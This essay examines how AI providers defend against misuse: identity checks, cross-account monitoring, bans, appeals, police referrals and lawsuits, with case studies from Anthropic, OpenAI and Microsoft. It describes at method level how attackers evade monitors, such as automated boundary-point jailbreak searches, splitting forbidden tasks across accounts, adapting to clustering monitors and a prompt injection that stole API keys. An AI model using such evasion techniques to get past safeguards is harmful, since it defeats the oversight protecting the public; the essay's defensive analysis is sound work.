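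Anthropic has concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. Its classifiers reliably protected the information they were built to restrict, but they let through work on new toxins that could serve as either medicines or weapons, because the text of such a request doesn't show how the researcher will use the answer. In a trusted-user programme, the provider can also consider who is asking and which institution they work for.

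An identity check can't establish what a person intends. A scientist in a state weapons programme may have a real passport and a real university post. Criminals can use someone else's documents, and stolen identity data is plentiful. One extortion group in Anthropic's report took hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from a single technology provider. A verified customer can also resell access or lend it to a friend. OpenAI acknowledges in *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* that it doesn't expect the additional information to prevent all misuse, and it keeps its other safeguards in place.

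A verified-access programme changes which attacks work. An attacker who wants the less restricted model has to steal a verified member's access, pass as a suitable member, or persuade a real one to help. Persuading a member is much like recruiting an insider, and carries the same risk that the member will report the approach. But the attacker needs only one corrupt member, and a larger programme gives them more people to choose from.

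### What the checks cost everyone else

Every extra step at sign-up loses some customers. Suppose a provider gets a million new customers a month and 5% of them would give up if asked for a passport. The provider would lose 50,000 customers a month by checking everyone, but only 500 by checking just the 1% who want sensitive capabilities. This is a strong commercial argument for tiers, but it leaves accounts in the ordinary tier cheap to replace, so any forbidden help that attackers can get from the ordinary model stays about as cheap as before.

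The loss of privacy is harder to measure. People ask models about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, and a provider that has checked their passports can attach a legal name to those conversations. Anyone who stole both the documents and the conversations could do a lot of harm. Anthropic considers keeping some data necessary for identifying misuse, and reports that researchers linked to states of concern have abused arrangements under which it keeps no records. But customers such as hospitals and law firms may have good reasons to want those arrangements.

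Checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. An independent security researcher may lack an employer to vouch for them, and a student may lack the right documents or the money for a hardware key. A small company may not want to sign a contract with unlimited liability. Some of these customers will settle for the standard model, while others will go to a provider with fewer checks.

Excluding whole institutions or countries is even cruder. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for military use. These researchers had reached Claude despite rules meant to keep them out. Stricter enforcement would mostly have stopped harmless work, and those with the most to hide would have had the strongest reason to pay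 a better reseller to get around it.

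## Monitoring across sessions and accounts

An attacker who gets past the sign-up checks still has to send requests, which the provider can examine. Batch-level monitoring looks for attacks across many exchanges, sessions or accounts instead of judging each exchange alone, so the provider can still use evidence from earlier sessions when the attacker starts a new one.

### What an attacker learns from a refusal

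Most classifiers in use judge one exchange at a time. If someone sends 1,000 slightly different versions of a forbidden request, such a classifier judges each one with no record of the others. The attacker, however, can learn from every decision, because even a service that reveals only whether it blocked a request gives away a little information about whether the latest change helped.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), introduced the automated search of that name, which found universal jailbreaks for two of the strongest classifier systems in use. The search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. People had earlier spent some 3,700 hours attacking a version of Anthropic's system, for rewards of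 up to $15,000, and found only one universal jailbreak.

The two prices leave out most of what an outsider would have to spend on such an attack. AISI spent months developing the search, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the providers had agreed not to ban. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), the full paper on the attack, reports that the search draws many flags. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the provider banned each account at its hundredth flag, the attacker would go through 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, these would cost $16,500, or 50 times as much as the queries.

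AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, and doubts that better classifiers for single exchanges would be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed countermeasures to this particular attack.

### Earlier work on image classifiers

Researchers met the same problem years ago in programs that label pictures. An attacker could alter a picture slightly, look at the label, and alter it again until the program mistook a dog for a truck. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing each user's recent pictures and comparing every new picture with the 50 most similar ones. Their detector flagged the new picture if its average distance from those 50 was too small. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would be flagged.

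One type of attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 detections, while another needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. Both rates are about one detection every 51 queries, which is close to the detector's maximum because it needed 50 earlier pictures and could start afresh after each detection. Chen and colleagues counted each detection as an account the attacker would have to replace. When they disguised the similarity between the pictures in the longer attack, it still set off at least 100 detections on average.

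But the detector examined each user separately, so an attacker with about 300 accounts could have completed the shorter attack undetected by sending 49 queries from each. *Blacklight* (2020), which introduced a later detector, argued that the earlier one flagged only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), detectors such as Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as little as 0%. They compared each query with all the stored ones and reacted when two were similar enough to meet a threshold that someone had to choose. A looser threshold catches more attackers, but also more people who happen to send similar pictures.

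This choice is harder for text. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that an attacker can reword a request freely. Ordinary users also often send similar requests. A monitor therefore has to judge similarity by meaning, and then decide whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

### From a score to a decision

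A provider that monitors across accounts might work as follows.

1. Score: a classifier rates each exchange for suspicion, say from 0 to 1, and blocks the clearest cases at once.
2. Store: the provider keeps the exchange, or a compressed version of it, together with the score.
3. Link: software groups exchanges that have similar content or come from connected accounts.
4. Review: when a group looks suspicious enough, a more capable model reads it and passes the worst cases to people.
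5. Act: the provider decides what to do about the accounts involved.

Scores that mean little separately can add up. Ten exchanges that each score 0.4 would all pass a monitor with a threshold of 0.8, but if they belong to one group, their total score of 4 may justify a closer look.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind, with a language model as the reviewer. The monitor converts each exchange into a list of numbers, and exchanges with similar content have similar lists. It compares the new list with the average of each existing group and adds the exchange to the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. With a million stored exchanges in 10,000 groups, this takes 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

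The monitor was tested on cyberattacks that an AI system had split across many accounts, hidden among a much larger number of harmless conversations. The table compares this monitor with one that checks a single conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
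| 10 | Linked | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking helped somewhat, but both monitors did worse when harmless traffic grew. On a real service, harmless conversations presumably outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to one.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, although it was not designed to. Six testers who had full knowledge of how it worked attacked successive versions for two months, making over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak after switching names, so as related activity accumulated in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag a request.

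### Why a weak monitor might be enough

A monitor that misses most forbidden requests may still catch most attackers if each attacker needs many answers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this argument when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the leading models. He imagined a small team of would-be bioterrorists who aren't top experts and would need at least hundreds of queries to get the equivalent of many hours of advice. The provider would offer its biology model only to customers who had passed an identity check. Several different monitoring programs would score their exchanges with the model, and people would read the most suspicious 0.1%. One confirmed case would lead to a permanent ban and a report to the FBI.

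Suppose a monitoring system detects only 5% of an attacker's forbidden queries. The chance that it misses all of the first 100 is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so it has a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker before they have all 100 answers.

The result depends heavily on how many answers an attacker needs. It also applies to only one attacker, while a provider has to worry about all of them, so the last column below assumes 200 attackers who act independently.

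| Answers needed | Chance of catching one attacker in time | Chance that at least one of 200 finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 79% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 70% |
| 200 | 99.996% | 0.7% |

To address the objection that one of many attackers would get lucky, Greenblatt suggested a rule that if more than three FBI investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the model are open at once, the provider must shut down the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable. If attackers came one after another and the provider shut down the service at the fourth investigation, the chance that anyone had finished by then would be about 2.3%, however many more attackers were waiting. The rule would help much less if many attackers were active at the same time, or if reviewers took weeks to read flagged queries. To limit the harm from slow review, Greenblatt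 proposed pausing access for users who have many queries awaiting review.

Greenblatt also considered whether between one and 30 really good answers would be enough to do harm. He thought they probably wouldn't help much with bioterrorism, but acknowledged that the disagreement might depend on this point. One commenter replied that a model better than human experts might make real progress on a weapon in a few queries, and would also attract governments, which can otherwise just hire experts. Greenblatt agreed, but thought the world might already have changed radically by the time such models existed. He worried about one exception, a specialised system that designs viruses or proteins largely by itself. He hoped its uses would be narrow enough for a person to check every request, but still found the prospect scary.

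For computer crime, Greenblatt thought a provider could tolerate far more misuse. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't vastly better than they are does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. He guessed that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal queries below 100,000. That assumption about the model's ability is now much weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. One instruction to such a model could start hundreds of actions. Greenblatt's calculation might still work if the provider monitors each action, because each gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

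Like the formula for the cost per success, the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which may be its weakest point. Suppose that one attacker in ten has a jailbreak that fools the monitors every time, and that the monitors flag 5.6% of everyone else's forbidden queries. The average is still about 5%, but the provider now catches only 90% of attackers, and the other 10% hardly increase their risk by asking more questions. To address this, Greenblatt proposes using monitors that differ from one another and banning people before they can practise. AISI's search supports the case for bans, since it relied on hundreds of thousands of queries from protected accounts. But a ban can't stop someone from practising on an imitation of the monitors built from open-weight models, and Greenblatt would allow the red team that tests his scheme to do the same.

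### How many innocent people a monitor flags

When attackers are rare, even an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent people. Suppose that a provider has 10 million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and that its monitor flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users, so fewer than one flagged user in 100 is an attacker. In general, if a share *π* of users are attackers, and the monitor flags a share *t* of attackers and *f* of innocent users, the proportion of flagged users who are attackers is

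*πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)*

At 15 minutes per case, reading all these cases in a month would take about 16 full-time reviewers. A provider can reduce this work by first checking the flagged users with a better, more expensive model. If that model clears 99% of the innocent users and flags 90% of the attackers, reviewers are left with about 100 innocent users and 81 attackers, while nine attackers are wrongly cleared.

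Limiting who gets risky capabilities, as the trusted-access programmes described earlier do, also makes monitoring more accurate without changing the monitor. If 10,000 verified customers have access to a sensitive biology model and ten of them are attackers, the original monitor flags nine attackers and about ten innocent customers.

As with limits on flagged requests, frequent users run a higher risk of a false flag. In Greenblatt's scheme, people read 0.1% of all queries, most of them presumably innocent. If each innocent query had that chance of selection, a biologist who sent 1,000 would have a 63% chance of having at least one read. This may be acceptable if the reviewer then clears the biologist, but not if every flag led to a ban. At one setting, the monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built refused 1.47% of harmless conversations, which would mean 14,700 refusals a day on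 a service with a million harmless conversations a day. With error rates this high, it is better for a flag to trigger an extra check than a punishment.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Some misuse gives a classifier very little evidence, because many people ask the same kinds of questions for other reasons. In January 2025 a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

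The study, by some of the same researchers as the 2026 monitor, measured how much an attacker can gain by splitting a forbidden task into pieces. It used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and that weak models without safeguards usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, and the best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. A weak model got 50.6% right by breaking the questions into harmless-looking parts, putting those to GPT-5 and combining the replies.

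The researchers then measured how well classifiers could tell the harmful pieces from similar harmless ones. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a harmful example above a harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A classifier trained for this task scored 0.89 on conventional jailbreaks but only 0.76 on the pieces. The researchers next had models read each user's 30 most suspicious requests together. The trained classifier improved only to 0.79, but a larger model rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still make the monitor less accurate by hiding the harmful pieces among many harmless requests. The approach also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to that person.

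*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where the provider cannot link an attacker's accounts. Suppose a harmful task requires three answers, each of which the provider would give to anyone, and three accounts each ask for a different one. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who combines the answers on their own computer. If the provider sees exactly the same thing in both cases, no monitor can tell them apart, however intelligent it is, so the provider must either refuse the strangers or help the attacker.

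Sun and colleagues proved that a provider can sometimes escape this dilemma if attackers follow a fixed plan and never retry. For example, if legitimate customers with such requests use long-standing accounts and attackers use fresh ones, the provider can be stricter with newcomers. But if attackers can retry and see which requests get through, they eventually succeed against any monitor that rarely refuses legitimate customers. In experiments with 91 tasks, none of the ten monitors stopped these attacks while refusing no more than 1% of legitimate requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. In this respect, monitoring depends on the same account checks that make bans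 expensive for attackers.

### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Linked monitoring works very well against attackers who don't expect it. Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of the monitor designed by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. It reduced the success rate of AISI's automated attack from 77% to 0%, and of another automated attack from 80% to 9%. When the researchers adapted their attacks to the monitor, the success rate rose to as much as 100%.

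This kind of monitor has to group related requests, recognise when a group is an attack, and avoid blocking ordinary customers whose requests end up in that group. Sabolić and colleagues found weaknesses in all three tasks. Some attackers might want the monitor to block innocent customers, because that could force the provider to switch it off.

These results don't establish what such an attack would cost on a real service. The monitor received only the text of requests, with no account information, and it blocked requests without banning anyone. The attacks could use between 9,600 and 250,000 queries for each forbidden request. An attacker who learns from refusals has to trigger some, so a provider that also counts flags per account could still make the search expensive. But grouping requests by content alone looks too easy to evade for a provider to rely on.

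### What providers say they run

Providers already do some linked monitoring. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding tool against about 30 targets, with software that split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, which is why Brown, Bhargav and colleagues cite the case.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process much like the five steps above. Automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then assess them in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. If the staff find a serious violation, OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

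OpenAI also has responses that don't require a reviewer's verdict. On certain GPT-5.6 models, it may run extra checks on every request from an account that has recently sent many potentially risky requests about biology or cybersecurity. Activity in Codex can trigger these checks in ChatGPT. The checks can delay answers even to unrelated questions, and they end after a period without further risky activity. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so starting a new session no longer completely resets how the model treats them.

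Business customers make it harder to link requests to one person, because a single company's account may carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, recommends but doesn't require that these companies attach a stable code to each user's requests, preferably a scrambled version of an e-mail address or user number so that OpenAI doesn't learn who the person is. OpenAI can then block one user instead of the whole company, but it relies on the company to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

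None of these documents states how many attackers the systems catch or how many innocent people they flag, so an outsider can't repeat the base-rate calculation with real figures.

### Monitoring and privacy

Linking exchanges requires keeping them, or at least something derived from them. Chen and colleagues saw the privacy risk in 2019 and stored compressed numerical descriptions of users' pictures instead of the pictures. This partly protects privacy, but a human reviewer can't judge a person's intentions from a list of numbers.

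OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a policy under which the company doesn't store eligible customers' requests or the model's answers after processing, and its staff can't review them. The safety systems compatible with this policy judged each interaction separately. OpenAI acknowledged that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, so its monitoring of these customers could miss them.

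In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing to close the gap. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, without the underlying text. The data can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys the customer controls.

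This protects confidential material better than an ordinary log, but it makes review harder. A reviewer who receives only a signal can't easily tell a false alarm from an attack, and false alarms are probably more common. An attack spread over several customers also seems harder to link together when each customer's data is encrypted with a different key. OpenAI could ask a customer to share the flagged conversation, which should work well when one employee misuses a company's account but badly when the company itself is the attacker.

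Anthropic requires log retention for its most capable models, even for businesses whose contracts had promised zero retention, which lets its staff read flagged exchanges. Some customers avoided those models as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic has acknowledged that the rule is unpopular and that the company could lose business if its rivals don't adopt the same one. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

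## Choosing what happens to an attacker who is caught

When monitoring identifies a likely attacker, the provider can do anything from refusing one request to suing the person who sent it. Harsher responses hurt attackers more, but they also do more damage when the provider has mistaken an innocent customer for an attacker. Responses also differ in how much they reveal to an attacker about the defences.

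| Response | Cost to an attacker | What an attacker learns | Cost of a mistake to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One attempt | This wording failed | An answer they needed |
| Warning | Almost nothing | The provider has noticed the account | Worry, and perhaps avoiding legitimate topics |
| Slower or weaker service | Time, or worse answers | Little, if the change is hard to notice | Poorer work, perhaps without knowing why |
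| Suspension | Some days without the account | Roughly which activity went too far | Interrupted work |
| Ban | The account and anything paid in advance | The provider has found the account, though not always how | Loss of the service and perhaps of saved work |
| Sharing identifiers with other providers | Accounts elsewhere | Nothing, until those accounts close too | Exclusion from several services at once |
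| Referral to police | Possibly arrest and prison | Nothing, until the police act | A police visit, and possibly a record |
| Civil suit | Legal costs, damages, seized websites, public exposure | Whatever the provider puts in its court filings | Legal costs and a damaged reputation |

### What attackers learn from each response

Attackers can use refusals as feedback even without an automated search. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an operator building an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. When Claude refused some of the requests, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. An Iranian malware developer met refusals on nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but got further by breaking the work into smaller tasks.

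A ban reveals less if the provider delays it. Someone banned right after a suspicious request can guess what gave them away, while someone banned 100 requests later has little idea. But a delay also gives the attacker more chances to succeed. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker left alone for 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding, compared with 2.4% in the earlier example, where each attempt carried a 20% risk of a ban.

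One compromise is to provide weaker service, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. ActuIA reports that when the model's classifiers flag a request, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. It cites Anthropic as saying that the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A false alarm is therefore less harmful to an innocent user than a refusal would be, because the user still gets an answer.

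A suspension can also give the customer a way to regain access. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude, or using it from a country where the company doesn't offer it, it can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that fail the check. An honest customer loses a few minutes and some privacy, while a reseller with 1,000 accounts has to find 1,000 identities. Some criminals could probably find that many. One criminal in Anthropic's report lured people to fake verification pages, had them complete genuine identity checks for other online services, and then took over the verified sessions.

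### Ban counts and appeals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the number of users who appeal on its Transparency Hub. The table compares its figures for the first half of 2026 with those for the same months of 2025.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 42,000 |
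| Appeals per 100 bans | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Bans overturned per 100 appeals | 2.9 | 10.6 |

Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to attackers. The company also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries, and resellers open thousands of fraudulent accounts. Much of the sixteenfold increase may come from those two groups.

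The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. If Anthropic's reviewers judged the appeals correctly, at least 42,000 bans were wrong, or 0.37% of the total. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to the lower figure, because a customer who has lost months of work has more reason to appeal than a reseller with thousands of disposable accounts. But some innocent people surely moved to another service instead of appealing.

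Anthropic's reviewers overturned a much larger share of appealed bans in 2026 than in 2025. Either Anthropic made more mistakes or its reviewers became more generous, and the figures don't show which. An innocent user needs to know the reason for a ban to dispute it, but an attacker who gets the same explanation learns what to avoid next time.

With millions of bans, a provider can investigate only a few cases closely enough to justify a harsher response. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that, of the 832 accounts Guru and colleagues studied, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while 54 (6.5%) had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The share of attackers Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, possibly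 because attackers became more dangerous or because Anthropic got better at finding the dangerous ones.

Counting an attacker's techniques doesn't help much in deciding whom to refer to the police. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. One state-sponsored spying operation used 30, the same number as many medium-risk attackers, but received the maximum risk score of 100 because the model carried out most of the attack by itself.

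OpenAI reports its disruptions by network, which makes them hard to compare with Anthropic's. It disrupted and reported over 40 networks in the roughly 20 months to October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a network from Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to trick young men in Indonesia. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) notes that the company also banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more clusters of banned accounts, both probably from China.

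### Attackers who come back

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned every account it could connect to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic, and informed the authorities and other affected AI companies.

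The platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks, they were developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through businesses with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic had used most of the responses short of a lawsuit, and the operator seems to have lost some accounts and a few days of work as a result. The classifier had already blocked the dangerous part of the original request.

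Other operators prepare for bans by spreading their work across many accounts. One person in Bangladesh produced fake political news through 29 Claude accounts in rotation, so losing any one would have removed about a thirtieth of the operation's capacity. Anthropic banned the accounts, said it expected the people behind them to try again, and built detectors for the operation's habits, which are harder to replace than an e-mail address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that did return after an earlier disruption.

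Providers can help each other find attackers by sharing information. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after an earlier disruption, and the tip led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. But sharing bans also spreads mistakes. If Anthropic had passed on all its bans in early 2026 and other providers had copied them automatically, the owners of 42,000 wrongly banned accounts could have lost access to several services. A successful appeal to one company wouldn't necessarily have restored access to the others.

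Some bans come too late to have much effect. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished system runs on local computers with a different model, so the ban stopped only further development.

A developer can also name the attacker publicly. Anthropic named a French advertising agency and an Istanbul technology company that it linked to influence operations, and both presumably have customers who might care. It withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases because it did not claim they meant harm and thought identifying them could put them in danger.

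### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has gone further than a ban. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) describes how a group the company calls Storm-2139 collected customers' leaked login credentials from public sites and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models. The group then altered what the services would do and resold the access, with instructions for making prohibited material such as fake intimate images of celebrities. CyberScoop reports that the group's members and customers generated thousands of images that broke the rules.

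Microsoft divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users. Banning the accounts involved would have punished their owners, who were customers whose credentials the group had stolen.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website essential to their business, which hurt the group immediately, before Microsoft had publicly named anyone. The case also gave investigators more information about how the operation worked.

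When the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members speculated online about who the John Does were. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others e-mailed the lawyers to blame fellow members, and one e-mail alleged that a single proxy service had over 3,500 users. Such tips can be valuable, but a rival could also use one to get an innocent person sued.

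In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The company left the prompts and images out of its filings so the case wouldn't help anyone repeat the abuse.

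Microsoft said that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. No judgment against the four seems to have been widely reported since. According to the amended complaint, Yadegarnia appears to live in Iran, where an American judgment would be very hard to enforce. His lasting losses may be the website and his anonymity. Microsoft considers the members' reaction a sign of powerful deterrence, but their quarrelling in a chat channel is weak evidence that any of them stopped.

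### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police. The case shows that lives can depend on whether a company only bans a user or also refers them to the police, although it didn't involve a known jailbreak.

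O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then found a violation serious enough for a ban, but no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI's rules required for a referral. Seek Your Sounds reports that the threshold is also high because OpenAI tries to avoid the distress of an unnecessary police visit.

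The ban didn't keep the suspect off ChatGPT completely. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered the suspect's second account only after the police released the suspect's name. It then gave that account to the police. O'Leary's letter doesn't state when the suspect opened the account or what they used it for.

OpenAI had begun revising its referral rules several months before the letter, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Under the revised rules, a user doesn't have to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI can treat violence as a possible imminent risk. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. A provider that loosens its criteria could also reconsider whether to refer accounts it recently banned. OpenAI evidently didn't do this for the suspect's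 account in time, since Global News reports that the police heard about it only after the shooting.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. British Columbia still sued the company in California in September, arguing that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the suspect's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

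A provider has to set one rule for everyone it flags, which makes calling the police a harder choice than it looks in hindsight. Suppose a provider flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, it might refer 500 accounts to the police, including two of the ten. Under a looser rule, it might refer 10,000, including eight. The looser rule gives the police a chance to stop six more attackers, but it also sends them to about 9,500 more people who were writing a thriller, venting or in distress. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

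If a provider bans a dangerous person without referring them to the police, that person can learn that the provider has noticed them, while nobody who could intervene knows about them. The provider may also lose track of the person if they return under another name. When there is a threat to life, it may sometimes be better to refer the person first and let the police advise on when to close the account.

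### Attackers who have no account

A ban can't reach the author of a prompt injection who has no account with the provider. The account involved belongs to the victim.

A Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September report planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system to obtain the keys the company used to pay for models from several providers. The attacker then used the stolen keys to run further attacks against the same company and others. In a follow-up campaign, the attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried but failed to get access to an unreleased Claude model.

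In a case like this, a provider can cancel the stolen keys, but that also interrupts the victim's business until it installs new ones, and the attacker loses only a source of free computing. To impose anything harsher, the provider has to find the attacker through other traces, such as the server that hosted the instructions or the place where the stolen data went. Takedowns, police referrals and lawsuits are still possible, as they were for Microsoft, but they take far longer than a ban.

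Providers therefore need a separate response for customers whose accounts were hijacked. Banning the account punishes someone who has already lost money and discourages other customers from reporting break-ins. Suspending the account's key and phoning the owner would stop the attack just as quickly.

### When the provider pays instead

On 12 June 2026, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak by ordering the model's provider, Anthropic, to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, but that the company understood it to be about a way of bypassing the safeguards.

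The order came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that intelligence services in countries like China and Russia could get the models and use them for cyberattacks. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The government did not publish the order.

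Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent that time working with Anthropic on the model.

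Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards. RANE (2026) notes that it would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. Because of the jailbreak, honest programmers lost the model for 19 days and then had to use a weaker one for some of their work. Anyone who had been using the jailbreak lost the same access as everybody else, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the order led to action against an attacker.

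Making providers bear the consequences of attacks gives them a strong reason to invest in safeguards, which they might otherwise neglect because much of the harm falls on outsiders. British Columbia's lawsuit could have a similar effect on referrals. But a provider that expects to lose its best product over a single jailbreak also has a reason to discourage people from looking for one. A hostile competitor or government might even see publishing a jailbreak as an easy way to get a rival's model withdrawn.

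### Researchers who attack in good faith

Researchers who test a model's safeguards send much the same requests as attackers. A safe harbour is a provider's promise not to punish researchers who follow its rules. To be useful, the promise has to cover bans as well as lawsuits, since a researcher who loses access to a model can no longer study it.

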